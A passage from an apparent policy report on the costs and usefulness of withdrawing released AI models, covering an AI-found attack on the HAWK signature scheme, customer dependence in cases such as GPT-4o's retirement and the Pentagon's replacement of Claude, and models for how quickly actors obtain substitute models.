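
A model can also discover something that remains true after its developer switches the model off. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published an attack that Mythos Preview had found on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and $100,000, with occasional guidance from a human who was not a specialist in the field.

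HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The public key describes the grid in a form that hides its simple structure. Anyone who recovers that structure can forge signatures, but recovering it gets steeply harder as the number of dimensions grows. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had proved that an attacker who knew a suitable symmetry of the grid could work in a grid with half as many dimensions. Nobody knew of such a symmetry for HAWK until Mythos Preview found one.

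*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) estimates that the attack reduces the work of recovering a key for HAWK-512, one of the two proposed versions, from 2<sup>150</sup> basic operations to 2<sup>108</sup>. That is about four trillion times less work, though still far more than any computer can do. Straznickas and Weis recovered a key for HAWK-256, a smaller version meant as a challenge for code-breakers, in a few hours on one server. HAWK's designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew the scheme the next day, explaining that larger keys would fix it but would make HAWK uncompetitive.

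If Anthropic deleted every copy of Mythos Preview, HAWK would be just as weak, because anyone can read the proof and run the attack without the model. Deleting the paper and the code wouldn't help either, because a cryptographer who remembered which symmetry to use could work out the rest again.

But others were finding attacks on HAWK at about the same time. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes a weaker attack from an anonymous preprint dated 17 July, eleven days before Anthropic's announcement. Hengyi Luo later posted it to a forum for the standard and credited GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model. Two academic cryptographers, Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026), also published an attack that summer. For HAWK-512, theirs requires solving lattice problems in 385 dimensions, compared with 513 for the earlier method and 257 for Anthropic's. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey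 and colleagues, 2026) goes further, describing an algorithm that would break the scheme efficiently, but only if four unproven assumptions hold. Even without Mythos, HAWK's security would probably have been in doubt within months.

An assessor should be careful about counting such near-misses as independent. In the same month, two teams posted papers on another open problem in cryptography just over three hours apart. Both credited GPT-5.6 with the core ideas, according to *When Two Cryptographers Independently Confirm a Break, Ask Which Model They Used*. If both teams used the same model, their papers don't show that anyone would have solved the problem without it.

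The attack on HAWK did little harm because nobody had deployed the scheme. A similar attack on a scheme that banks already used would be much worse, since most organisations need years to change the cryptography in all their systems. Withdrawing the model would still help somewhat, because customers could no longer use it to find more flaws. Before closing the service, the developer should search its logs for flaws that customers have already found, so that it can warn whoever has to fix them.

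### What rivals would have known anyway

An assessor judging a demonstration needs to estimate what each rival would know without the release, and when it would have found out the rest. It helps to estimate this separately for feasibility, method, score and budget, because a rival may already be sure that something is possible but not know how to do it.

Learning a fact earlier doesn't always mean acting on it earlier. Let K be the number of months after the release until a rival would have learned the key fact on its own, and R the number until it has the chips and staff to use it. Without the release it can start at the later of the two, max(K, R). With the release it knows at once and can start at R. The time it gains is

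max(K, R) − R

Suppose Alder, the invented company from earlier, announces that its coding model can find flaws in industrial software. A rival that would have needed 12 months to learn that this was possible gains all 12 if it has idle chips, but only two if it must wait ten months for a data centre. If the news leads the waiting rival's board to rent chips, so that it can start after four months, it gains eight. A rival that already had the result in its own laboratory gains nothing.

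K is hard to estimate. Cottier puts it at six months for GPT-3 and the research behind it, with a 90 per cent range of one to 18 months. That estimate is for 2020, when few companies trained large models. Many more developers now work on similar problems, so K is probably shorter for most capabilities, though it could still be long for a very surprising result. Rivals' papers, patents, job advertisements and chip orders from before the release are useful evidence. The developer should also ask its researchers to write down an estimate before the launch, because almost any result looks obvious afterwards.

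An assessor shouldn't treat the estimates for different rivals as independent. Commey assumes in his mathematical model that each actor looks for a substitute separately and that no common shock affects them all. A demonstration is such a shock, since every rival hears about it on the same day. An assessor using acquisition rates from before the release should raise them for all capable rivals together.

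Developers often argue that a release does no extra harm because someone else would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ignore this argument when deciding whether to publish, and to ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. Otherwise, every laboratory can excuse itself by pointing to the others. Shevlane and Dafoe are right about that decision, but anyone deciding whether to withdraw a released model needs to forecast realistically what rivals will do, and that includes considering what other laboratories were about to publish.

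Once a developer has announced a result, it can't take back the basic demonstration. It can only withhold details it hasn't yet revealed, such as the training method, the code and the model's raw reasoning. Delay works best before the first announcement. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, and thinks both delays probably slowed other developers significantly.

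Alder should also consider how it explains a withdrawal. If it announces that it is pulling its model because the model can write working attacks on water pumps, it confirms that ability to every rival that had doubted the model could do this. Alder could give the details to regulators and the pumps' manufacturers and tell the public only that it had found a serious security problem. Some customers would trust Alder less for withholding the details, and journalists would probably find them out within a few weeks, but by then the manufacturers might have a fix ready.

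## Users and infrastructure: measuring the cost of switching a model off

A developer that hosts its model can switch it off within minutes, but everyone who relied on it then has to manage without it. People come to depend on a model because it is useful, so a developer can't entirely prevent dependence without giving up much of the reason for the release.

### How people come to depend on a model

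Dependence on a model usually starts with habit. People learn how to phrase requests and which answers to double-check, and some become fond of its manner. They may dislike a replacement even if it scores higher on every test.

Firms also build software around one model's behaviour. Suppose an insurer's program sends 10,000 claims a day to a model, and its engineers have adjusted their instructions until 99.9 per cent of the replies follow the fixed layout the program needs. With the same instructions, an equally capable model might produce that layout only 97 per cent of the time, which means 300 failures a day instead of 10. The insurer would have to rewrite and retest its instructions before it could switch. If it had fine-tuned the hosted model on old claims, it would have to repeat the fine-tuning too, because the tuned weights are on the developer's servers.

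Staff can lose skills they no longer practise. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using an AI tool that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy. When they worked without the tool, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Because the team compared records instead of running a trial, a heavier workload or a different mix of patients may explain part of the drop. The tool was a narrow image-recognition system, far simpler than a frontier model. If the effect is real, though, switching off such a tool would leave patients worse off for a while than if the hospital had never bought it.

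Contracts and official approvals make switching even harder, especially in public services and the military. Scientific American reports that the Pentagon has to remove its connections to a model one by one, and that any replacement must pass strict security reviews before it can be used on a classified system. A specialist told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. Operators also learn how a particular model tends to fail, and that knowledge is of little use with its replacement.

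### A model, a supplier or a capability

The harm from withdrawing a model depends on what its customers can't replace. They may need that particular model, the company that supplies it, or similarly capable AI from any supplier.

A customer who depends only on a particular model can move to another from the same company, often by changing one line in a program. A US government order inadvertently tested this in June 2026. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order, received on 12 June, barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked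 Export Controls* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have built much on it. Anthropic called it a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but the number of people who can use a model is a poor measure of how many depend on it.

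Losing a supplier is harder, because the customer needs new accounts, contracts and security approvals. The customer can still switch if another company sells a good enough model.

Some users depend on a capability, whichever supplier provides it. A hospital that has dismissed its medical typists can switch between transcription models, but it can't easily do without any. Only this kind of dependence makes a capability hard to withdraw everywhere. If a government ordered all developers to stop offering the capability, every user would lose it at once and have no substitute. Barnett, who rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, suggests making restraint less disruptive by letting people keep using existing models while governments restrict the development of new ones. That works only if the existing models are safe enough to leave running.

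### GPT-4o's removal and return

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT without advance notice. Paying customers protested, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the sudden removal a mistake.

OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as brainstorming and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. In response, it adjusted the personality of later models and gave users more control over tone. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice, and this time it carried out the removal.

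OpenAI's only figure for how many people were affected is that 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which would be 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) points out that only paying subscribers could select a model, so the share was probably higher among those who had a choice. If OpenAI counted all its users and one in twenty paid, 0.1 per cent of users would be 2 per cent of subscribers. The figure also doesn't measure how much each person minded, and OpenAI did not publish how many people had protested in August.

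So a fairly small group delayed the withdrawal by about six months. These customers had a newer model from the same supplier, in the same interface, at no extra charge, and they mostly missed GPT-4o's manner. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes that manner as complacent and people-pleasing. This is a problem for a developer that wants to withdraw a model because it flatters people, since the users most attached to it may be those who most enjoy the flattery.

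Both removals were partial. In February, OpenAI kept GPT-4o available through its API, so firms that had built software on it did not have to switch models that day.

### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best-documented case of a large organisation replacing a frontier AI supplier. The Pentagon demanded to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In mid-February 2026, an official warned that the government might end the partnership but would need an "orderly replacement", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

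On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for vendors whose products might endanger national security. He gave the military up to six months to stop using Claude. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reported that few alternatives were ready. Elon Musk's xAI had only recently agreed to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems, and Axios' sources doubted Grok could match Claude. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were available only in unclassified systems.

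Claude was also part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that analyses classified data and helps choose targets. McNamee, citing the Washington Post, wrote that the military was using it in its campaign in Iran and would continue until a replacement arrived. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start the transition from the tools in use there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

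The six months ran out around the end of August, before the work was finished. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90 per cent had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that the Maven work had moved "months ago". Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the replacement was complete and had not affected operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. A Spanish news report from 20 October, Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026), says that the Pentagon stopped using Claude more than a month after Hegseth's deadline and that nobody had explained the delay.

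The replacement therefore took roughly seven and a half months. Part of that time went into getting rival models approved for classified networks, which an ordinary business wouldn't have to do. The dispute was also in court, which may have made the deadline seem less firm. But the Pentagon had plenty of money, a strong political reason to hurry, and a supplier whose product kept working in the meantime. A hospital group whose supplier disappeared overnight would have none of these advantages.

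Michael and Sankar had reasons to describe the change as painless, since Michael had been a party to the quarrel and Sankar's company, Palantir, sells Maven. Michael said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. But that official attributed the difference to restrictions on GenAI.mil, the military's unclassified AI platform, which offered no API and no way to build agents. Even a good fallback model can leave people much less productive if the tools around it are missing.

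The case is still in the courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked the blacklisting measures before her, but Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, stresses that her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Anthropic also challenged the label under a different law in Washington, where an appeals court upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to one. A win for Anthropic might remove the label, but the Pentagon would still have moved its work elsewhere.

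Civilian agencies had a different problem, which was how briefly their access to Claude was guaranteed. In September the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, extended a deal offering Claude at $1 per user, but only until 31 October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). An agency would be unwise to build much on a model it can count on for only one more month.

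### When the customer wants control of the switch

In June 2026 a US national-security memorandum required that vendors be unable to disable mission systems unilaterally. Commanders don't want a company, or someone who has hacked or threatened it, to stop their software in the middle of an operation.

The rule limits withdrawal because a developer that serves a model from its own machines can normally switch it off without asking anyone. There are several ways to take that power away, and they have different effects:

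- The contract could oblige the developer to keep the service running until the government agrees to end it. A developer that discovered a dangerous fault would then have to persuade officials before it could act.
- The government could run its own copy of the weights. Withdrawal would then require a recall.
- The system could switch to another supplier's model whenever the first one stops. The developer could then withdraw its model freely, because doing so would no longer disable anything.

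The last arrangement protects the operation without forcing anyone to keep a faulty model in service, but it costs more to build and works only if the other model is good enough. A developer negotiating such a contract should settle who in the government can approve a shutdown, how quickly that person must answer, and what evidence they will want. The developer can still withdraw the model from its other customers.

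### Notice periods and sudden interruptions

Developers routinely retire old models, usually after warning customers. Anthropic has promised API customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI announced GPT-5's retirement from ChatGPT about three months ahead. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers on its Enterprise plan had until 19 February, six days longer than most users. Enterprise and education customers whose work relies on older models can also keep some of them for a limited period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

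These notice periods suit a firm that needs a few weeks to adjust its instructions and run its tests, but they would be far too short for an organisation that needs as long as the Pentagon did. A policy on routine retirement also doesn't guarantee notice in an emergency, as Fable 5's customers found out. Even a planned retirement can be abrupt. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users of Codex, an early coding model, about three days' notice, then kept it available to researchers after they complained that their experiments relied on it.

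Frequent retirements have one benefit, which is that customers who must change models several times a year get practice at it and learn which parts of their systems break. OpenAI, for example, removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after releasing it.

Some evidence on the effects of a sudden interruption comes from Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for most of April 2023 after an order from the country's data protection authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers' activity on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in Italy and elsewhere in Europe. In their first study, of more than 8,000 users, output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for getting around the block increased.

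A later study by the same economists, covering more than 36,000 users, had different results. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones got less routine work done. This difference is a good reason not to treat "output halves" as a general estimate. Both studies also date from when ChatGPT was a few months old and few companies had built products on it. An outage in 2026 could do much more damage, though users also have more alternatives.

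### What to measure

An assessor needs four quantities for each group of customers, because an average over all of them would hide the few that can't cope.

1. The number of customers, N. A developer can count accounts, but one account may belong to a company that serves a million people, so the assessor should ask large customers who relies on them.
2. The share with a tested fallback, f. A paragraph in a contingency plan doesn't count. The customer should have run its real work on the other model for at least a day and checked the results. The fallback also has to be independent. If both models run in the same data centre, one failure can stop both.
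3. The days that the others need to migrate, M. The count should run from the decision to the last piece of work moved, including contracts and approvals. At the Pentagon the last tenth was still unfinished after the deadline.
4. The harm per customer for each day without the model, h. Past outages and short drills give better figures than surveys, in which customers can exaggerate or simply guess.

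If the developer gives n days' notice and customers start to migrate as soon as they hear, the cost of the outage for one group is roughly

C = N × (1 − f) × h × max(0, M − n)

The formula assumes that every day without the model does the same harm, which is often wrong. A firm may catch up easily after one day but lose customers after ten. The formula also measures all harm in money, so an assessor should list deaths and injuries separately.

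Commey's model of release policies includes a related one-time loss under controlled access, which could come from "correlated service failure". His baseline sets this loss to zero. That may be fair for a newly released AI model, but it understates the loss from hosted access once hospitals and utilities rely on the model.

### A worked example

Suppose Alder, the invented company from earlier sections, hosts its coding model for three groups of customers. The figures in this example are also invented.

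| Group | Customers | Tested fallback | Days to migrate | Harm per day each | Cost if Alder closes without notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual programmers | 200,000 | 80% | 2 | $5 | $0.4 million |
| Software firms | 3,000 | 50% | 20 | $2,000 | $60 million |
| Water utilities | 40 | 10% | 120 | $50,000 | $216 million |

The 40 utilities make up about one in 5,000 customers but account for 78 per cent of the cost, and Alder could phone all of them in an afternoon.

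Now suppose criminals are using the model to attack water pumps, causing $4 million of damage each day the model stays open to the public. Alder has to compare that damage with the cost of the outage. Assume that the utilities can be trusted and that Alder can watch their accounts closely enough to prevent misuse.

| What Alder does | Outage | Misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes to everybody at once | $276.4 million | $0 | $276.4 million |
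| Closes to everybody after 20 days | $180 million | $80 million | $260 million |
| Closes to everybody after 120 days | $0 | $480 million | $480 million |
| Closes at once, but serves the utilities for 120 days | $60.4 million | $0 | $60.4 million |

If Alder has to treat all its customers alike, it should wait 20 days before switching the model off. Each of those days costs $4 million in criminal misuse but saves at least $4.8 million in outages. After day 20, only the utilities are still migrating, and another day would save just $1.8 million. If Alder can exempt the utilities, it should cut off everyone else immediately.

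The decision would also change if 90 per cent of the utilities had tested a fallback before the trouble started. Switching the model off for everyone at once would then cost $84.4 million and be better than waiting. Alder could have made such a test a condition of sale. It should also repeat the calculation with pessimistic and optimistic figures, since a tenfold error in the estimated daily harm is quite possible and could reverse the decision.

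### Whether a costly switch is still a switch

Dependence doesn't make a release irreversible, because the developer can still turn the model off. Anthropic turned Fable 5 off on the day the order came, and OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o. On the grades set out at the start, dependence usually makes a release reversible at a high cost, which is much better than the position with published weights. The exception is when a skill or an organisation has disappeared completely. For example, if a city's last experienced dispatchers have retired, it can't recover their skills by turning off the software.

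But people decide differently when switching a model off would be very disruptive. OpenAI gave in to its subscribers within a day. In the middle of a military campaign, the Pentagon kept using a supplier it had officially called a security risk, because it had no replacement ready. While a decision is delayed, the model can still be stolen or distilled. A developer judging whether it could reverse a release should therefore also ask whether it would accept the disruption.

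Competition between suppliers makes it easier to switch a model off if the customer has already tested and approved another company's model that does the job well enough. Several companies sold frontier models in February 2026, but this was little help to the Pentagon, which had cleared only one of them for its most sensitive work. Michael has since called relying on only one model a mistake, whatever one thinks of the dispute, and the Pentagon now uses several.

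Competition should also shorten the delay before a model is switched off, because a developer has less reason to hesitate when its customers can change suppliers in a day. But it may still hesitate for fear of losing those customers permanently, and a regulator should expect this and not mistake it for concern about users. Competition doesn't help if every supplier's model has the capability that causes concern.

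## Estimating how long withdrawal would still make a difference

The calculation for Alder, the invented company whose coding model criminals were using against water pumps, assumed that withdrawing the model would end the attacks. But some of the criminals would switch to another model that could do the same job. A withdrawal affects only people who don't yet have a substitute, and there are fewer of them every month. An assessor therefore has to estimate how quickly the people they worry about will find a substitute.

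### Adding up the ways to get a substitute

Commey built his mathematical model for developers deciding whether to withhold an AI model. It also applies to withdrawal, because someone who has lost access to a model is in much the same position as someone who never had it, except that they have had longer to look for a replacement.

Every way of getting a substitute has its own acquisition rate λ. If there were only one way, the chance of still having nothing after t years would be e<sup>−λt</sup>. With several independent ways, those chances multiply, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents:

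e<sup>−λ₁t</sup> × e<sup>−λ₂t</sup> × … = e<sup>−(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)t</sup>

So the rates add up to a total, Λ. The mean wait for a substitute is 1/Λ years, and the chance of having one by time t is 1 − e<sup>−Λt</sup>. A rate can be greater than 1. At a total of 2 a year, the mean wait is six months and the chance of having a substitute within a year is 86 per cent.

Suppose a criminal group could get a substitute for Alder's hosted model in four ways, with these illustrative rates:

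| Way of getting a substitute | Rate per year | Mean wait if it were the only way |
|---|---|---|
| Independent development | 0.5 | 24 months |
| Other firms' open releases | 0.8 | 15 months |
| Distillation of Alder's model | 0.6 | 20 months |
| Theft of Alder's weights | 0.1 | 120 months |

Independent development and open releases would exist without Alder. Their rates add up to 1.3 a year, which gives a mean wait of 9.2 months for a substitute. Distillation and theft come from Alder's release, and they raise the total rate to 2.0 a year and cut the mean wait to six months. If Alder withdraws the model after three months, the chance that the group already has a substitute is 1 − e<sup>−2.0 × 0.25</sup>, or 39 per cent.

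If closing the model ends distillation and theft at once, the total falls back to 1.3, and a group with no substitute on that day waits another 9.2 months on average. Multiplying that wait by the chance that a group has no substitute yet gives the average time that a withdrawal leaves a group without a model.

| Alder withdraws after | Chance the group already has a substitute | Average time without a model |
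|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0% | 9.2 months |
| 3 months | 39% | 5.6 months |
| 6 months | 63% | 3.4 months |
| 12 months | 86% | 1.2 months |

If many such groups together cause $4 million of damage a day, withdrawing the model after three months prevents about 170 days' worth, or $680 million. That exceeds the $276.4 million that outages would cost customers if Alder closed the model to everybody at once. Withdrawal stops being worthwhile about 8.4 months after release, when the damage it would prevent falls to the cost of the outages. If Alder can keep serving the water utilities while they migrate, the outages cost only $60.4 million and withdrawal stays worthwhile for nearly a year and a half. Both periods are probably overestimates, because outages cost more as more customers depend on the model.

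### Where the simple sum goes wrong

Commey assumes that the rates are constant and independent, and that an actor either has an adequate substitute or has none. None of these assumptions is quite true.

The routes are not independent when one event speeds up several of them. If another company publishes the weights of a strong coding model, some groups can use it as it is, distillers get a better model to start from, and other developers can study how it works. If that doubled every rate in Alder's example, the mean wait would fall from six months to three.

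The times different actors wait for a substitute aren't independent either. Suppose ten groups each face the rates in the example. If they obtained substitutes independently, the chance that all ten had one after three months would be less than one in 10,000. But an open release would give all ten a substitute on the same day, and at a rate of 0.8 a year, the chance of such a release within three months is 18 per cent. An assessor who treated the waits as independent would badly underestimate the risk that a withdrawal achieves nothing.

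A constant rate means that a developer who has worked on a substitute for a year is no closer to finishing than one who has just started. That might be reasonable for leaks, but it's wrong for most engineering projects. Commey suggests extending the model with a Weibull curve, which allows the rate to rise over time. With the same six-month mean and a shape parameter of 3, the chance of having a substitute by three months is about 9 per cent instead of 39, and by twelve months it is over 99 per cent instead of 86. If real projects follow a curve like this, withdrawing early achieves more than the constant-rate model predicts, and withdrawing late achieves less.

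Rates also apply to whole routes, not to the steps within them. A thief must wait until they have both the weights and enough chips to run them, so adding separate rates for the two would make theft look faster than it is.

Withdrawal can change the rates. In Commey's model, actors put more effort into finding a substitute when access is worth more to them. A criminal group that can use Alder's API has little reason to look for a substitute until the API closes. Before the withdrawal, its rate was probably lower than the assessor assumed, and afterwards it was probably higher.

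### How far open models trail closed ones

Open releases are the easiest of these routes to measure, because anybody can test the models and look up their release dates. The tests closest to Alder's problem are in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. It compared open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. One network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

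GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On the 32-step network it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Open models from January to September 2025 had trailed closed models by six to ten months, so the gap has narrowed.

Others have found similar gaps in hacking ability. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also matched GLM-5.2 to a closed model from February. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, compared the later GLM-5.3 with the best closed models and found a gap of six to seven months.

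Estimates of the lag in general ability vary more. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. When it required the open model to score higher, the lag grew to six months. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeated an estimate of six months to a year, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks models can complete, though Mozilla campaigns for open models.

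Part of the disagreement is about when to measure the lag. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open model, and it was 93 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so measuring on launch day gives the smallest figure.

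The estimated lag depends even more on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* collected results from 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI also thinks its figure may be too low, partly because open models tend to do worse on private tests. The developers of open models may be tuning them more aggressively to the public ones.

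A model can also score well overall but be weaker at the particular ability that worries an assessor. Moonshot ranked Kimi K3 behind only the strongest closed models overall, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking.

For a model like Alder's, AISI's figure of four to seven months is the best starting point. It gives a rate for open releases of 1.7 to 3 a year, two to four times the 0.8 in the example. With a rate of 2.2, from the middle of that range, the chance that a group has a substitute after three months rises from 39 to 57 per cent. The 57 per cent is probably a little too high, because some open models were trained on closed models' answers and the example counts distillation separately, so some distillation is counted twice.

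### From a matching score to a working substitute

Commey treats the lag between releases, the time an actor needs to get a substitute, and the time until somebody deploys an attack or a fix as three separate quantities. The benchmark estimates measure only the lag between releases, and an actor's wait for a substitute can be longer or shorter than that.

Withdrawal can still make a difference after an equivalent open-weight model is released, because somebody has to run the new model and get useful work out of it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. Someone who will only use their own computer may therefore have to wait months after a data centre could run an equivalent.

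AISI's simulated networks also have no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model that breaks into one of them might fail against a bank. But some attacks require little beyond the model. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

The wait can be shorter than the lag because an adequate substitute doesn't have to match the withdrawn model. If an open model from last year can already break into an old water pump, criminals lose little when Alder withdraws its better one. A rival can also steal or distil a model without waiting for an open release. A weaker model may also be cheap enough that its users can afford many more attempts. At advertised prices, a long run on AISI's networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19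 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

All these estimates are limited because a lag is known only for abilities that open models have already matched. On Raschka's scale, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 337, and nobody can yet say when an open model will reach 368. AISI warns that its figure doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

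Anthropic's statements about Mythos Preview show how uncertain such estimates are. In May its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). On 29 September, about five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic said in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that similarly capable models had arrived, and gave GLM-5.3 as its example. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and may have overrated GLM-5.3. Even so, anyone who had counted on a year of safety after April had good reason to revise that plan by the autumn.

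### Whether one more release matters

Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that people should judge an open model by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to what someone could already do with existing tools. If criminals can already download three models that break into water pumps, publishing a fourth adds little to what they can do. By the same reasoning, withdrawing one of the four would do little to stop them.

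Commey turns this into a formula. If a model is worth q to an actor and the actor's total acquisition rate without it is λ, then by time t the release has added an expected

ΔC = q × e<sup>−λt</sup>

to what the actor would have had anyway. At the rate of 1.3 from Alder's example, this is 27 per cent of q after one year and 2 per cent after three. A release can therefore do a lot of harm in its first months and still make almost no difference to what criminals can do three years later.

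The argument is sound for a single decision, provided the substitutes are adequate and the right people have them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* notes that it also needs an agreed baseline, which is often hard to establish. A developer comparing its model with last month's open releases will find much less added risk than one comparing it with a textbook and a search engine.

Judging each open release by how much it adds to the existing risk works badly as a rule for a whole industry. Suppose criminals find a substitute at a rate of 1.3 a year, and one open release raises that rate by 0.1. Their mean wait falls from 9.2 months to 8.6, or by about 20 days, which the developer can fairly call a small effect. If ten developers reason the same way and each release adds 0.1, the rate reaches 2.3 and the mean wait falls to 5.2 months. Each release also becomes part of the baseline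 for judging the next.

The marginal-risk argument can also obscure differences in who has access to substitutes. A state may have had a comparable model for months, while a teenager with a grudge against a school has none until somebody publishes one with instructions. Averaging their access would give an inaccurate picture of both.

### Which actors lose most from a withdrawal

Commey separates sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminal groups, from ordinary defenders and from opportunistic attackers, who would misuse a model if it were easy but wouldn't go to much trouble to get one. The distinction matters because the rates he assumes differ between these groups.

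| Actor | Assumed rate per year | Chance of having no substitute after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 39% |
| Ordinary defenders | 0.70 | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0 | Nearly 100% |

At these rates, withdrawing the model hurts opportunists most, which is good, but it also hurts defenders more than it hurts sophisticated adversaries. This order depends on the rates. If those adversaries found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, 82 per cent of the adversaries and only 22 per cent of the defenders would still have no substitute after a year, and withdrawal would look much better.

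How useful the model is to each side can also matter more than how quickly each side finds substitutes. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them. After a year, the release has still added slightly more to the adversaries' capability than to the defenders'.

The best reason to withdraw a model that states have already matched is to keep it from opportunistic attackers. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a model criminals can run privately is a bigger threat than a stronger one available only to selected organisations. On this view, the important date is when an adequate model becomes easy to get, rather than when the first intelligence agency has one.

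However, a rate of about zero is too low for opportunists in late 2026, because companies such as Featherless sell access to open models to anyone with a credit card, and Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions without safeguards. If opportunists found a substitute at a rate of 1 a year, 37 per cent of them would still have none after a year. Withdrawing a hosted model would still delay them, but only for months.

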